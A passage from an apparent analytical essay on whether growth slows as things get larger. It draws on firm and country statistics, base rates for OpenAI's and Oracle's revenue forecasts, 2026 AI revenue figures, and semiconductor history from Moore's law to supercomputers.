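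### How fast can an industry scale up?

Burns's industries mostly grew in peacetime, at rates far below those of AI. Industries can grow faster when demand suddenly jumps and buyers stop worrying about cost. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, collected such cases to estimate how quickly factories could produce robots. For each case, they compared annual production growth before and after war raised demand.

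| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0× | 4.65× |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0× | 1.7× |

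Growth sped up in every case, even though output was already larger. But only American tanks and synthetic rubber came close to fivefold growth, and synthetic rubber started from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière also chose these cases because production surged, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. The wartime booms depended on governments that could redirect entire economies, and production dropped sharply once the demand ended.

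These figures are counts of objects, so the closest comparison within AI is the number of chips per training run. That number grows 1.69-fold a year, which is well within the range of the table.

Current robot production doesn't follow a simple size pattern either. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output has been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière think this pace is probably anomalous, partly because fast doubling is much easier from a tiny base. Manufacturers make 570,000 robotic arms a year, and that output doubles only about every eight years. Drone production is 28 times as large, yet it doubles in less than three years. Robotic arms are the oldest of these categories, so age fits the difference better than size does. Growth in arm production also picked up in the 2010s, when Chinese manufacturing expanded, after a long plateau.

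### Large economies are steadier, not slower

Among countries, the clearest statistical effect of size is on volatility. Lee, Amaral and colleagues, in *Universal features in the growth dynamics of complex organizations* (1998), studied the gross domestic product (GDP) of 152 countries from 1950 to 1992. They grouped countries by the size of their economies, after adjusting for average world growth, and measured how much annual log growth rates varied within each group. The standard deviation fell as a power of GDP:

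σ ∝ GDP^(−0.15)

If one economy is ten times as large as another, the spread in its growth rates is thus about 71% as wide, and if it is a hundred times as large, the spread is half as wide. As with firms, the spread narrows much more slowly than it would if each economy were a collection of independent units, and the distribution of growth rates was tent-shaped.

Lee and colleagues considered the exponent the same as the one for firms, although Frey, Matin and colleagues (2017) later put the firm exponent nearer 0.25 in *Universal fluctuations in growth dynamics of economic systems*. Both exponents describe how much less growth rates vary as size increases. A forecaster therefore has reason to expect fewer booms and collapses in the United States than in Iceland, but no reason to expect slower growth.

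### Catching up with richer countries

The better-known claim that countries grow more slowly as they develop is about income per head, not the size of the economy. India, for example, has one of the world's largest economies but a low average income.

Poor countries have good reasons to grow faster than rich ones. An extra machine adds more where machines are scarce, and a country behind the technological frontier can copy what others had to invent. Economists call this catch-up convergence, and they usually test for it with an equation that looks much like the size rule:

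growth = a − β ln y₀

Here y₀ is income per head at the start of the period. A positive β means that countries with lower incomes grow faster.

In 1986 William Baumol reported strong convergence since 1870 among 16 countries, all of them rich by the end of the period. Bradford De Long objected two years later that this selection almost guaranteed the result, since a country that started poor could enter the sample only by growing quickly. When De Long chose countries that had looked promising in 1870, most of the convergence disappeared. In 1991 Robert Barro reported almost no correlation between starting income and growth across 98 countries from 1960 to 1985. Poorer countries grew faster only when he compared countries with similar schooling and other characteristics. Kremer, Willis and You reported in 2021 that poor countries had, on average, been catching up since about 2000, even without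 such adjustments.

A follower economy slows because the gap it is closing shrinks, which doesn't imply that the leader slows. Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016) reports that income per head in the United States has grown by around 2% a year since 1870, even as it has risen about 17-fold. An AI developer that starts late could slow as a follower does, but developers at the frontier of training compute have no one ahead of them to copy.

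### The regression fallacy

Even a clearly positive β may not mean that countries are becoming more alike. In *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (1992), Milton Friedman recalled Horace Secrist's 1933 book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*. Secrist sorted businesses by their initial performance, saw the best and worst groups drift toward the average, and concluded that competition was making business mediocre. The statistician Harold Hotelling pointed out that the drift came from the sorting, just as sorting firms by starting size makes small ones seem to grow faster. If Secrist had sorted by final performance, the groups would have drifted apart. To test for convergence, he needed to check whether the spread across all the businesses had shrunk.

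Danny Quah made the same point about national incomes in *Galton's Fallacy and Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis* (1993). Suppose x is a country's log income relative to the world average, and that it changes according to

x(next) = 0.8 × x(now) + ε

where ε is random and unrelated to x. A country at 0.50 should expect to be at 0.40 next time, and a regression of growth on starting income has a slope of −0.2, which looks like convergence. But if the variance of ε is 36% of the variance of x, next period's variance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 times today's. The countries trade places, with new ones moving to the top and bottom, and the world becomes no more equal.

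Regression to the mean is a good reason to expect an individual extreme case to become less extreme, but it is a fallacy to infer from it a law that large or rich things slow down. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers applied regression to the mean to national growth rates in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014) and found that a country's growth in one decade is a poor guide to its growth in the next. Spells of growth above 6% a year per head lasted a median of nine years, and growth then typically fell close to the world average of about 2%.

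Pritchett and Summers used this to argue that forecasters should expect slower growth in China and India. Their argument rests on how unusual the growth was, so it would apply equally to a small country. China, the most populous country, had the longest spell of such rapid growth in their data, at over three decades.

### When growth rose with size

Over the longest period with estimates, the world economy grew faster as it got larger. *The Reality of Economic Growth* gives a common explanation that more people meant more inventions, and that inventions such as printing helped knowledge spread. By about 1500, technical progress had become fast enough to more than offset the scarcity of natural resources.

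Michael Kremer turned this idea into a model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the result, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. In a preindustrial economy, better technology mostly supports more people at the same low standard of living, so population grows in step with technology. Putting the two together gives

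g = k × S

where S is population and k is a constant. This is the opposite of the size rule. When population doubles, its growth rate also doubles, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

Kremer's estimates fit the model surprisingly well until the 1960s. In the year 1, the world had about 170 million people, and the population was growing by less than 0.1% a year. By 1960, it had reached three billion and was growing by nearly 2% a year. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which had the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

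*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Robin Hanson, 2000) fits a different curve to similar history, in which the world economy grows at a steady rate for a long time and then shifts to a much faster one. The economy took more than 200,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, about 900 years after farming spread, and about 15 years in the industrial era. Within each era, output grew at least a few hundredfold without slowing. On this reading, new ways of producing things caused the jumps, much as inventions restarted growth in Burns's industries, and size mattered less.

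*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (David Roodman, 2020) revisited the accelerating curve by adding random shocks to a model of world output since 10,000 BCE. The median simulation reached infinite output in 2047. Since output can't be infinite, Roodman took this as a sign that the historical pattern is unstable and must eventually end, rather than as a literal forecast. Growth in recent decades was already slower than the model would have predicted.

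In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. On that day, the world had about 8.3 billion people. Population growth had peaked at around 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Growth in world output also slowed, from almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 to about 3% afterward.

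Population growth slowed because incomes rose, and the size of the population had little to do with it. *The Reality of Economic Growth* describes how countries go through a demographic transition once incomes rise far above subsistence. Families have fewer children, so additional output no longer leads to additional people, and the feedback in Kremer's model stops working.

The ancient figures are doubtful. Timothy Guinnane argued in a 2023 paper, *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years*, that many widely used population estimates have almost no evidence behind them. Estimates of ancient output are weaker still. De Long partly inferred early incomes from population growth in the long series that Hanson used, so the series can't independently confirm a theory that links the two. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the data are too poor to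 distinguish smooth acceleration from a few large jumps.

It is much more certain that growth accelerated at all, because this follows from arithmetic. If population had always grown by 2% a year, the three billion people of 1960 would have descended from a single couple living around the year 900. Growth must therefore have been far slower for most of human history, when the population was much smaller. It remains uncertain whether greater size caused the acceleration or only accompanied it.

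### Which of these findings are about size?

Size itself is the explanatory variable only in the result on the volatility of national economies and in Kremer's model. In the volatility result, size explains how much growth varies but not its average rate. In Kremer's model, growth rises with size.

Industrial retardation offers better support for a discount, since it is widespread and concerns average growth. But it depends mainly on how much further a technology can improve and whether something newer is displacing it. A forecaster who relies on it needs evidence that progress in AI hardware is slowing or that buyers are turning elsewhere, and a large total isn't evidence of either. Convergence likewise depends on the distance to a leader. Regression to the mean applies most directly to AI computing, because fivefold annual growth is extreme by historical standards, but it would have applied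 just as much when the largest training runs were a thousandth of their present size.

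## What do base rates say about growth that is already exceptional?

Spending on AI is growing far faster than the sales of almost any large company, so the average growth of large companies may be the wrong comparison. The fastest growth rates fall with size, even where the average doesn't. Among American companies listed between 1951 and 1998, median sales growth was about 11% a year, both for all companies and for the largest by market value. At the 98th percentile, one-year growth was 122% among all companies and 48% among the largest.

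If large firms rarely grow very fast, something that has grown very fast while small should slow down as it becomes large. This is the best argument from firm statistics that growth in AI computing will slow, because it works even if size has no effect on average growth.

### The tail argument

Statisticians call the tent-shaped distribution of firm growth rates a Laplace distribution. Under it, the chance that a firm's log growth rate exceeds the average by more than x is

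P = ½ × e^(−√2 x/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation. Setting P to 1% gives x = 2.77σ. If σ is 0.5 among small firms, the top 1% starts 1.38 above the average. With average growth of zero, a firm at that point multiplies its sales by 4.0 in a year.

With the exponent of 0.2 from the firm data, σ falls to 0.2 for firms a hundred times as large. The threshold for the top 1% is then 0.55 above the average in log terms, a factor of only 1.7. About one in 36,000 of these large firms grows fourfold in a year, compared with one in 100 small firms.

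The narrower spread of growth rates among larger firms also supports cutting the log growth rate by a proportion rather than subtracting a fixed amount, a choice the regressions on average growth could not settle. When the spread narrows, every distance from the average shrinks by the same factor, so a firm that keeps its rank among firms of its size loses 37% of its excess log growth for each tenfold increase in size. Fivefold annual growth would slow to 2.8 times a year after a tenfold increase in size and to 1.9 times after a hundredfold increase. This is a much larger discount than any of the regressions imply.

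However, the spread may stop narrowing well below the size of the largest AI companies. In the Credit Suisse data, it stops at sales of around $3 billion. If σ fell only to 0.3, rather than 0.2, the top 1% would start at a factor of 2.3. The tail argument for slowing is therefore stronger for a start-up growing to $3 billion in sales than for a company growing from $50 billion to $500 billion.

### Luck or a lasting cause

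The tail argument compares different firms, but whether a single firm keeps growing fast as it gets larger depends on why it was growing fast. If each year's growth is a fresh draw from the distribution, the argument holds, because the firm needs new luck every year and that luck becomes less likely as the firm gets larger. If the growth has a lasting cause, such as a product that keeps improving, the firm doesn't need new luck to keep growing fast.

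Most firms probably have some of both. Suppose a lasting part accounts for a share r of the variance in growth rates, luck accounts for the rest, and both parts are normally distributed. After one year of exceptional growth, the best forecast of next year's excess growth is r times this year's. After n years, it is the average excess so far multiplied by

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3, a firm that has just grown fourfold can be expected to grow about 1.5-fold next year. If it has averaged fourfold growth for three years, the forecast rises to 2.2-fold, and after five years to 2.6-fold. A long streak is better evidence of a lasting cause because good luck is unlikely to last for years.

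Size doesn't appear in this formula, so it matters only if it changes the lasting part of growth, and we can't tell from the variance effect whether it does. If diversification fully explains the narrower spread, size only averages out luck, and a lasting source of growth can persist as size increases. But lasting growth may also weaken with size, because a new product that doubles the sales of a company with $1 billion in revenue would add only 1% to the sales of a company with $100 billion.

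### How long does fast growth last?

Sales growth is somewhat persistent. Between 1951 and 1998, 6.3% of American listed companies that survived for five years beat the median company's sales growth in every one of those years, about twice the 3.1% expected by chance. Over ten years the figure was 0.9%, against 0.1% by chance. Among companies that had already beaten the median five years in a row, 63% beat it again the next year. These figures measure sales per share, which removes much of the growth that companies buy by issuing new shares.

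Over five years, 7.5% of the largest companies by market value beat the median for sales growth every year, compared with 5.2% of the smallest. That fits the idea that size mostly averages out luck. Technology and pharmaceutical companies did better, at 8.5%. Profit growth showed no such persistence, and only 3.0% of companies beat the median for net income growth five years running. An AI developer could therefore keep increasing its sales without earning the profits to pay for more chips.

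Beating the median takes growth of only about 11% a year, so the spread of growth rates over longer periods is a better guide to whether extreme growth lasts. If each year's growth were independent of other years', good and bad years would partly cancel, and the spread of average annual log growth over five years would be about 45% (1/√5) of the spread for a single year. If differences in growth were entirely persistent, the two spreads would be equal.

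The gap between the median and 98th-percentile growth rates over five years was 35% of the one-year gap for all companies and 51% for the largest. So extreme growth behaved much more like a new random draw each year than like the result of lasting causes. Many of the extreme years were probably rebounds from bad ones, and rebounds reverse quickly. A record of ordinary companies also can't rule out a few exceptions whose growth has an unusually durable cause.

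### OpenAI's forecast and the historical record

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI projected revenue of $145 billion in 2029, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, or growth of 108% a year for five years. Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), in *Bayes and Base Rates*, compared this projection with the record of American public companies from 1950 to 2024. Their reference class, the set of past cases they treated as comparable, was the 18,897 five-year periods that companies started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars. These periods came from 2,229 companies, and sales did not grow by 108% a year in any of them.

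Growth in the reference class averaged 7.0% a year with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points, so OpenAI's forecast is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average. The odds of that would be around one in 10²¹ under a normal distribution, but Mauboussin and Callahan caution that real growth rates don't follow one. About one company in a thousand grew by 55 to 60% a year, whereas practically none would under a normal distribution.

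A tent-shaped distribution with the same average and spread raises the odds to about one in 1.4 million. If log growth rates, rather than percentage growth rates, follow the tent shape, the odds are roughly one in 30,000. At those odds, a sample of almost 19,000 periods would have about an even chance of containing no example. The lack of a precedent is good evidence that such growth is very rare, but the data can't show that it is nearly as unlikely as 9.5 standard deviations implies.

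A simpler estimate assumes no distribution. If something has not happened in N independent tries, its probability is likely below 3/N, which here is 0.016%. However, the tries are not independent, since the same company appears in many overlapping periods. Counting each company only once raises the bound to 0.13%. Mauboussin and Callahan put the starting probability at less than 0.1%.

Mauboussin and Callahan then give reasons to raise the estimate. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and four and a half years for Facebook, although many users don't pay. OpenAI also expected to report about $13 billion in revenue for 2025, roughly 3.5 times the year before. On the other side, they make a version of the tail argument, that the spread of growth rates tends to shrink as companies get larger.

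OpenAI's forecast of $200 billion in sales for 2030 also has no precedent when growth is measured from a year later, 2025. It implied growth of 72.7% a year, which no company with initial sales of $10 billion to $15 billion had achieved in almost 3,700 periods. No company with initial sales above $6.5 billion had achieved it either.

Oracle made a similar forecast for its cloud infrastructure business, from $10 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2025 to $166 billion in fiscal 2030, or 75% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan found no company with initial sales of $5.6 billion or more that had grown that fast. Oracle had signed contracts for much of the expected revenue, which is a good reason to forecast above the base rate. But a contract only helps if the customer can pay and Oracle can finish the data centers on time. The two forecasts also depend partly on each other, since OpenAI and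 Oracle are partners in Stargate, a project to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure.

OpenAI soon raised its projections, as Ghaffary (2026) reported in February in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. In their follow-up, *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) calculate that the new figures imply growth of 118% a year from 2024 to 2029, or 85% a year from 2025 to 2030. They added another year of data and still found no precedent for either rate. The closest was America Online, which grew 103% a year from 1997 to 2001 by merging with Time Warner, a company with more than five times its sales. Most of the 25 fastest growers in the class also relied mainly on mergers, which makes OpenAI's forecast even more unusual.

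### AI revenue so far

Actual revenue has grown faster than these base rates would have suggested. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis from August, adds OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue together. Anthropic's growth alone would exaggerate the trend, because it was overtaking a larger rival. The figures are run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year.

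| Period | Combined run rate at start | Combined run rate at end | Growth, annual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | 4.7× |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion | $105 billion | 7.5× |

Growth sped up while the total increased 50-fold, which is the opposite of what the size rule and the tail argument predict.

However, the total mixes two accounting methods. When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic records all $100 as revenue and counts the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that news reports put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion in September and $50 billion in October because the higher figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's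 method. A constant difference in method would not distort either company's growth rate, but it does inflate growth in the combined total when Anthropic's revenue is growing faster. It also inflates Anthropic's growth relative to OpenAI's if more of Anthropic's sales move to cloud providers.

Booked revenue shows that the boom is real. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Even at that slower rate, revenue would grow about 4.6-fold in a year.

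OpenAI slowed more sharply. Its revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. But at the end of November its run rate was around $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company expected, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. The Journal attributes the stall partly to the poor reception of a new model. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly and points out that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter.

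Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $131 billion, 25% more than the August total. If the two totals are about three months apart, combined revenue was growing 2.4 times a year, slower than in any period in the table. That figure is rough because the dates and definitions are imprecise, but growth clearly slowed in the autumn.

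Size may not have caused the slowdown. In August, You and Bye had already suggested that the surge might be temporary, because coding agents had become good enough to attract many new customers around the end of 2025. OpenAI's revenue followed a similar path after ChatGPT came out, growing more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. In both cases growth jumped after a breakthrough and then slowed, as it did for sulphur production after Frasch's invention.

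### What one or two years can show

One extraordinary year can greatly reduce the growth a company needs in later years to reach a high five-year average. Anthropic booked about $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, according to the research firm Sacra, which puts its starting point in the same size class that Mauboussin and Callahan used for OpenAI. If its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third quarter's, the year's total will be about $50 billion, 11 times as much as in 2025. The company would then need to grow about 38% a year for four more years to average 108% a year from 2025 to 2030. That would still be rare for such a large company, but much less rare than averaging 108% a year for five years.

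Mauboussin and Callahan applied the base rate to OpenAI, and that test remains open because the five-year period that began in 2024 does not end until 2029. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion in 2027, it would have to grow by 70% a year for the next two years to reach the original target of $145 billion. A two-month plateau makes reaching the target less likely but does not rule it out.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a good first year should count. Suppose the starting odds of a company growing 108% a year for five years are 1 to 10,000, and that half of the companies that succeed would grow 3.5-fold in the first year, compared with one in 500 of those that fail. A first year like OpenAI's would then multiply the odds by 250, to 1 to 40. The one in 500 is a guess, but a strong first year can easily make success hundreds of times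 more likely and still leave it improbable.

A short record is better at ruling out luck. If each year's growth were drawn independently from the tent-shaped distribution for small firms, with its wide spread of 0.5, growth of at least 3.1-fold followed by at least 4.7-fold would occur about once in 8,000 tries. Among thousands of companies, that could be a coincidence. Adding another 3.5-fold increase lowers the odds to about one in 540,000, even if the first part of 2026 is treated as a full year. Something more lasting than luck must have driven the growth, although this calculation can't show how much longer it will last.

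According to You and Bye, whether exceptional growth lasts depends partly on whether it comes from better models or from more people adopting them. Adoption usually slows after a few years. But if each model improvement brings in a new group of customers, revenue can keep growing fast as long as the models improve. A few years of revenue growth are consistent with both explanations.

### Which past cases are comparable?

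The base rate also depends on the reference class. Many readers of Mauboussin and Callahan's first article asked whether they should have compared OpenAI only with technology companies. Mauboussin and Callahan tried this with the original forecast of 108% a year.

| Reference class | Five-year periods | Average growth | Standard deviation | Standard deviations to the forecast | 3/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
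| All companies | 19,264 | 6.9% | 11.1 points | 9.1 | 0.02% |
| Information technology | 1,610 | 6.1% | 13.3 points | 7.7 | 0.2% |
| Software and services | 580 | 5.1% | 14.7 points | about 7 | 0.5% |
| Software | 350 | 5.4% | 14.7 points | about 7 | 0.9% |

The last column applies the 3/N rule to their counts. Technology companies did not grow faster on average, but their growth varied more.

Mauboussin and Callahan see the wish to narrow the class as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a specific scenario is more likely than a general one that includes it. They are right that no subset can contain a faster grower than the full sample does. But a forecaster wants to know how often companies like OpenAI grow this fast, and such growth can be more common in a subset than in the full sample. The problem with the narrow classes is that they are too small. With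 only 350 overlapping periods, growth this fast could easily be absent from the data even if it had a 1% chance of occurring.

Base rates also change over time. Among companies with initial sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, the standard deviation of five-year growth after inflation rose from 5.4 percentage points in the 1950s to 12.6 in the 1990s, and was 10.2 in the 2010s. Mauboussin and Callahan add that companies with more intangible assets, such as software and patents, grow faster and less evenly than others. But the full record already includes the integrated circuit and the commercial internet, so a new general-purpose technology doesn't by itself make that record irrelevant. A more specific weakness is that the record covers only public companies, while OpenAI is private and Anthropic grew mostly before it went public in November 2026.

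It also matters whether a forecast covers a whole company or only part of one. Oracle's cloud forecast looks unprecedented because it covers one division but is being compared with whole companies. If the division hit its target and the rest of Oracle did not grow, the company's total sales would rise by about 30% a year. That is still very fast for a company with $57 billion in sales, but much less extreme than 75%.

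OpenAI's run rate was flat in the autumn of 2026 while Anthropic's continued to rise, which is a reason to compare AI with whole industries instead of single firms. But most of the industries Burns studied slowed over time. AI can also be compared with other technologies. A technology's users can multiply much faster than its revenue, as ChatGPT's did, so fast adoption is weak evidence about how much money will be available for chips.

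As of late 2025 or 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies devoted to developing AI models with a run rate of at least $1 billion, according to You and Bye. Investors and forecasters study these two because they grew so fast, so forecasters should expect some regression to the mean, whichever reference class they choose. A fairer class would consist of the companies that were growing fastest at earlier dates, chosen without knowing what happened to them next.

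AI computing is an input that many firms buy, so its growth doesn't depend on any one company's sales. Cloud companies can pay for chips with profits from older businesses, and start-ups can pay with investors' money, so spending on computing can grow faster than AI revenue for a while.

Frontier training compute is even less like a firm, because if one developer stalls, another can continue the trend. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of sustaining the current pace for several more years. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 23%. But the developers depend on many of the same investors, chip makers and customers, so if one fails to keep up, the others probably will too. The true chance is therefore closer to 5%.

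## Did the semiconductor industry slow as it grew?

The semiconductor industry slowed by some measures but not others. The number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a leading chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, which is why chips are the usual counterexample to the idea that growth slows with size. But clock speeds almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s, supercomputers began improving more slowly around 2013, and revenue grew by only about 4% a year for two decades before growth sped up again. These slowdowns had different causes, so the implications for AI depend on which measure AI computing resembles.

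### Half a century of doubling

Putting more components on a chip saves money on packaging but raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip, so at any time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965), who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, put that number at 50 and noted that it had been doubling roughly every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

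The forecast held up well. Ten years later, the most complex chips had about 65,000 times as many components as in 1959. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split that growth into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times as large. Finer lines let about 32 times as many components fit in the same area. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", such as using less of the surface for wiring and insulation.

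Moore saw no reason for the first two factors to slow down soon. But the best layouts wasted so little space that cleverness could contribute at most another fourfold increase. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

Growth slowed because one of the factors behind it was running out, not because the total number of components had become large. The other factors, larger chips and finer lines, had together multiplied the number of components by about 1.5 a year, enough to double it every 1.7 years. A forecaster who knew which factor was running out could therefore estimate the new rate in advance. The same method works for AI training compute, where the length of training runs is probably the factor closest to its limit.

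Chips have stayed close to the new pace ever since. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had 2,300 transistors in 1971. NVIDIA's Blackwell, an AI chip introduced in 2024, has 208 billion, about 90 million times as many. That is one doubling every 2.0 years for 53 years. Blackwell combines two pieces of silicon in one package, but counting only one of them still gives a doubling every 2.1 years.

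Such a long record allows for little slowing under the size rule, g = a − b ln S. Doubling every two years is a log growth rate of 0.35 a year. At b = 0.01, which is more than Amaral and colleagues found among listed manufacturers, a 90-million-fold increase would have lowered that rate by 0.18 and lengthened the doubling time to about four years.

Moore's law is famous because it lasted, though, so it is a poor guide to how long exponential trends usually last. It was also partly a plan, since chip makers and their suppliers drew up shared roadmaps with targets for each generation. A company that fell behind could expect to lose customers. When progress got harder, the industry spent more to stay on schedule.

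### What it cost to keep doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much more. They write the rate of progress as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Doubling the density of chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed about the same, each researcher's contribution fell by a similar factor, or about 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in crop yields, in medicine and in more than 85% of the firms they examined. Chips are therefore typical in having become harder to improve, but research effort grew by an unusual amount to compensate.

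A constant rate of progress can therefore hide a size effect. By these figures, each doubling in density required about 14% more researchers than the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would have lowered the growth rate by about 13%. This cut is proportional, whereas the size rule uses subtraction, and it depends on how far the technology has already advanced.

Suppose the number of researchers stopped growing when the log growth rate was 0.35. After t years, the rate would be

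g = 0.35 / (1 + 0.068t)

After 15 years, progress would be half as fast, and chips would double in density every four years instead of every two. After 30 years, it would be a third as fast. The slowdown is gradual because slower progress uses up the easy ideas more slowly. If research productivity instead kept falling by 6.8% every year regardless of progress, growth would halve in about ten years.

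Factories have also become more expensive. Under Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the price of a leading-edge chip factory doubles about every four years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, spent roughly $20 billion on its first factory for the 3-nanometer generation, which entered mass production at the end of 2022. In *How chips got to $1T* (Hutcheson, 2026), the analyst Dan Hutcheson links rising costs to the shift from building chips in flat layers to building them upward, which raised the cost of processing each square inch of silicon at an unsustainable rate.

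However, the industry's total spending on machines barely grew. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Capital Equipment for Semiconductor Industry May See Slower Growth*, the revenue of companies that make chip-making equipment rose only from $37 billion in 2004 to $38 billion in 2014. Consolidation partly explains this. Around two dozen companies could make leading-edge chips in the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still can. The remaining companies could pay for costlier factories without a matching rise in total spending, but with only three left, further consolidation can't hold spending down much more.

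### Heat stopped the rise in clock speeds

The table shows growth before and after each of the main slowdowns.

| Measure | Growth per year before | Break | Growth per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components on the most complex chips | 2× | about 1975 | 1.4× |
| Clock speed of Intel's fastest processors | 1.3× | about 2005 | 1.03× |
| Combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers | 1.84× | about 2013 | 1.41× |
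| Chip industry revenue | 1.16× | about 2000 | 1.04× |

For decades, computers improved faster than transistor counts alone would suggest. The computing capacity of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?*. Smaller transistors also switched faster, and Moore pointed out in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster without producing more heat per unit of area.

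Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the details in 1974, in what engineers now call Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

A transistor's capacitance is the amount of charge it has to move for each volt. If engineers make every dimension 30% smaller, the transistor takes up half the area and its capacitance falls by 30%. They can then lower the voltage by 30% and raise the frequency by 40%, and the transistor uses half as much power. A chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and gives off no more heat than before.

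This stopped working around 2005 because chip makers could no longer lower the voltage much. Transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage grows exponentially as the switching voltage falls. With the voltage fixed, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one in half the area, so each generation would double the heat per square inch.

Chip makers instead gave up most of the growth in clock frequency. Intel's fastest processor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971 and 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, an increase of about 30% a year. By 2024 Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, an increase of about 2.5% a year. At the earlier pace it would have exceeded 500 gigahertz.

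Dennard scaling ended because of a physical limit on how much heat a chip can shed, and a much smaller industry would have hit that limit too. Transistor counts kept growing. Designers used the extra transistors to put more processor cores on each chip, which speeds up only programs that can divide their work among many cores. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to divide, so AI lost less from the end of Dennard scaling than most software did.

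### Supercomputers slowed for lack of money as well

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations. In June 1993, the 500 machines on the first list could together perform about 1.2 trillion operations per second. The list's combined speed grew 1.84-fold a year to reach 223 quadrillion by June 2013, then 1.41-fold a year to reach 13.8 quintillion by June 2025. If the earlier rate had continued, the 2025 total would have been about 24 times as high.

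The end of Dennard scaling is part of the explanation. A new generation of processors no longer brought a large increase in speed at the same power, so faster machines meant higher electricity bills. Budgets mattered too. Spending grew slowly at the governments and universities that own many of the largest machines on the list, and owners started keeping their machines for longer.

AI chips help separate the effects of physical limits from those of spending, because they come from the same factories as other chips and face the same limits on heat. The world's AI chips have far more total computing power than all the machines on the TOP500 list, yet that total roughly tripled in 2025, mainly because buyers spent much more. The two measures aren't fully comparable, because AI chips have also gained speed by using less precise arithmetic, which the TOP500 test doesn't count. Many AI companies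 also never submit their clusters to the list, so it misses some of the fastest recent growth. Even so, such a large difference in growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that growth in computing slows because the total has become large.

### Why revenue slowed while chips kept improving

Revenue depends on prices as well as output. If chip makers ship 50% more transistors in a year and the price of each falls by 30%, their revenue grows by only 5%. If the price stays the same, revenue grows by 50%. A change in how fast prices fall can therefore make the industry's revenue growth speed up or slow down with no change in the technology.

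A speaker in the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) explains that the price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, had fallen steadily since 1977 but leveled off from 1992 to 1995. Chip sales roughly tripled over those four years. Then manufacturers found they had built too much capacity, memory prices collapsed, and total sales fell by about 10%.

Taking several such cycles together, revenue grew quickly until 2000 and slowly for the next 20 years.

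| Period | Revenue growth per year | Revenue at the end |
|---|---|---|
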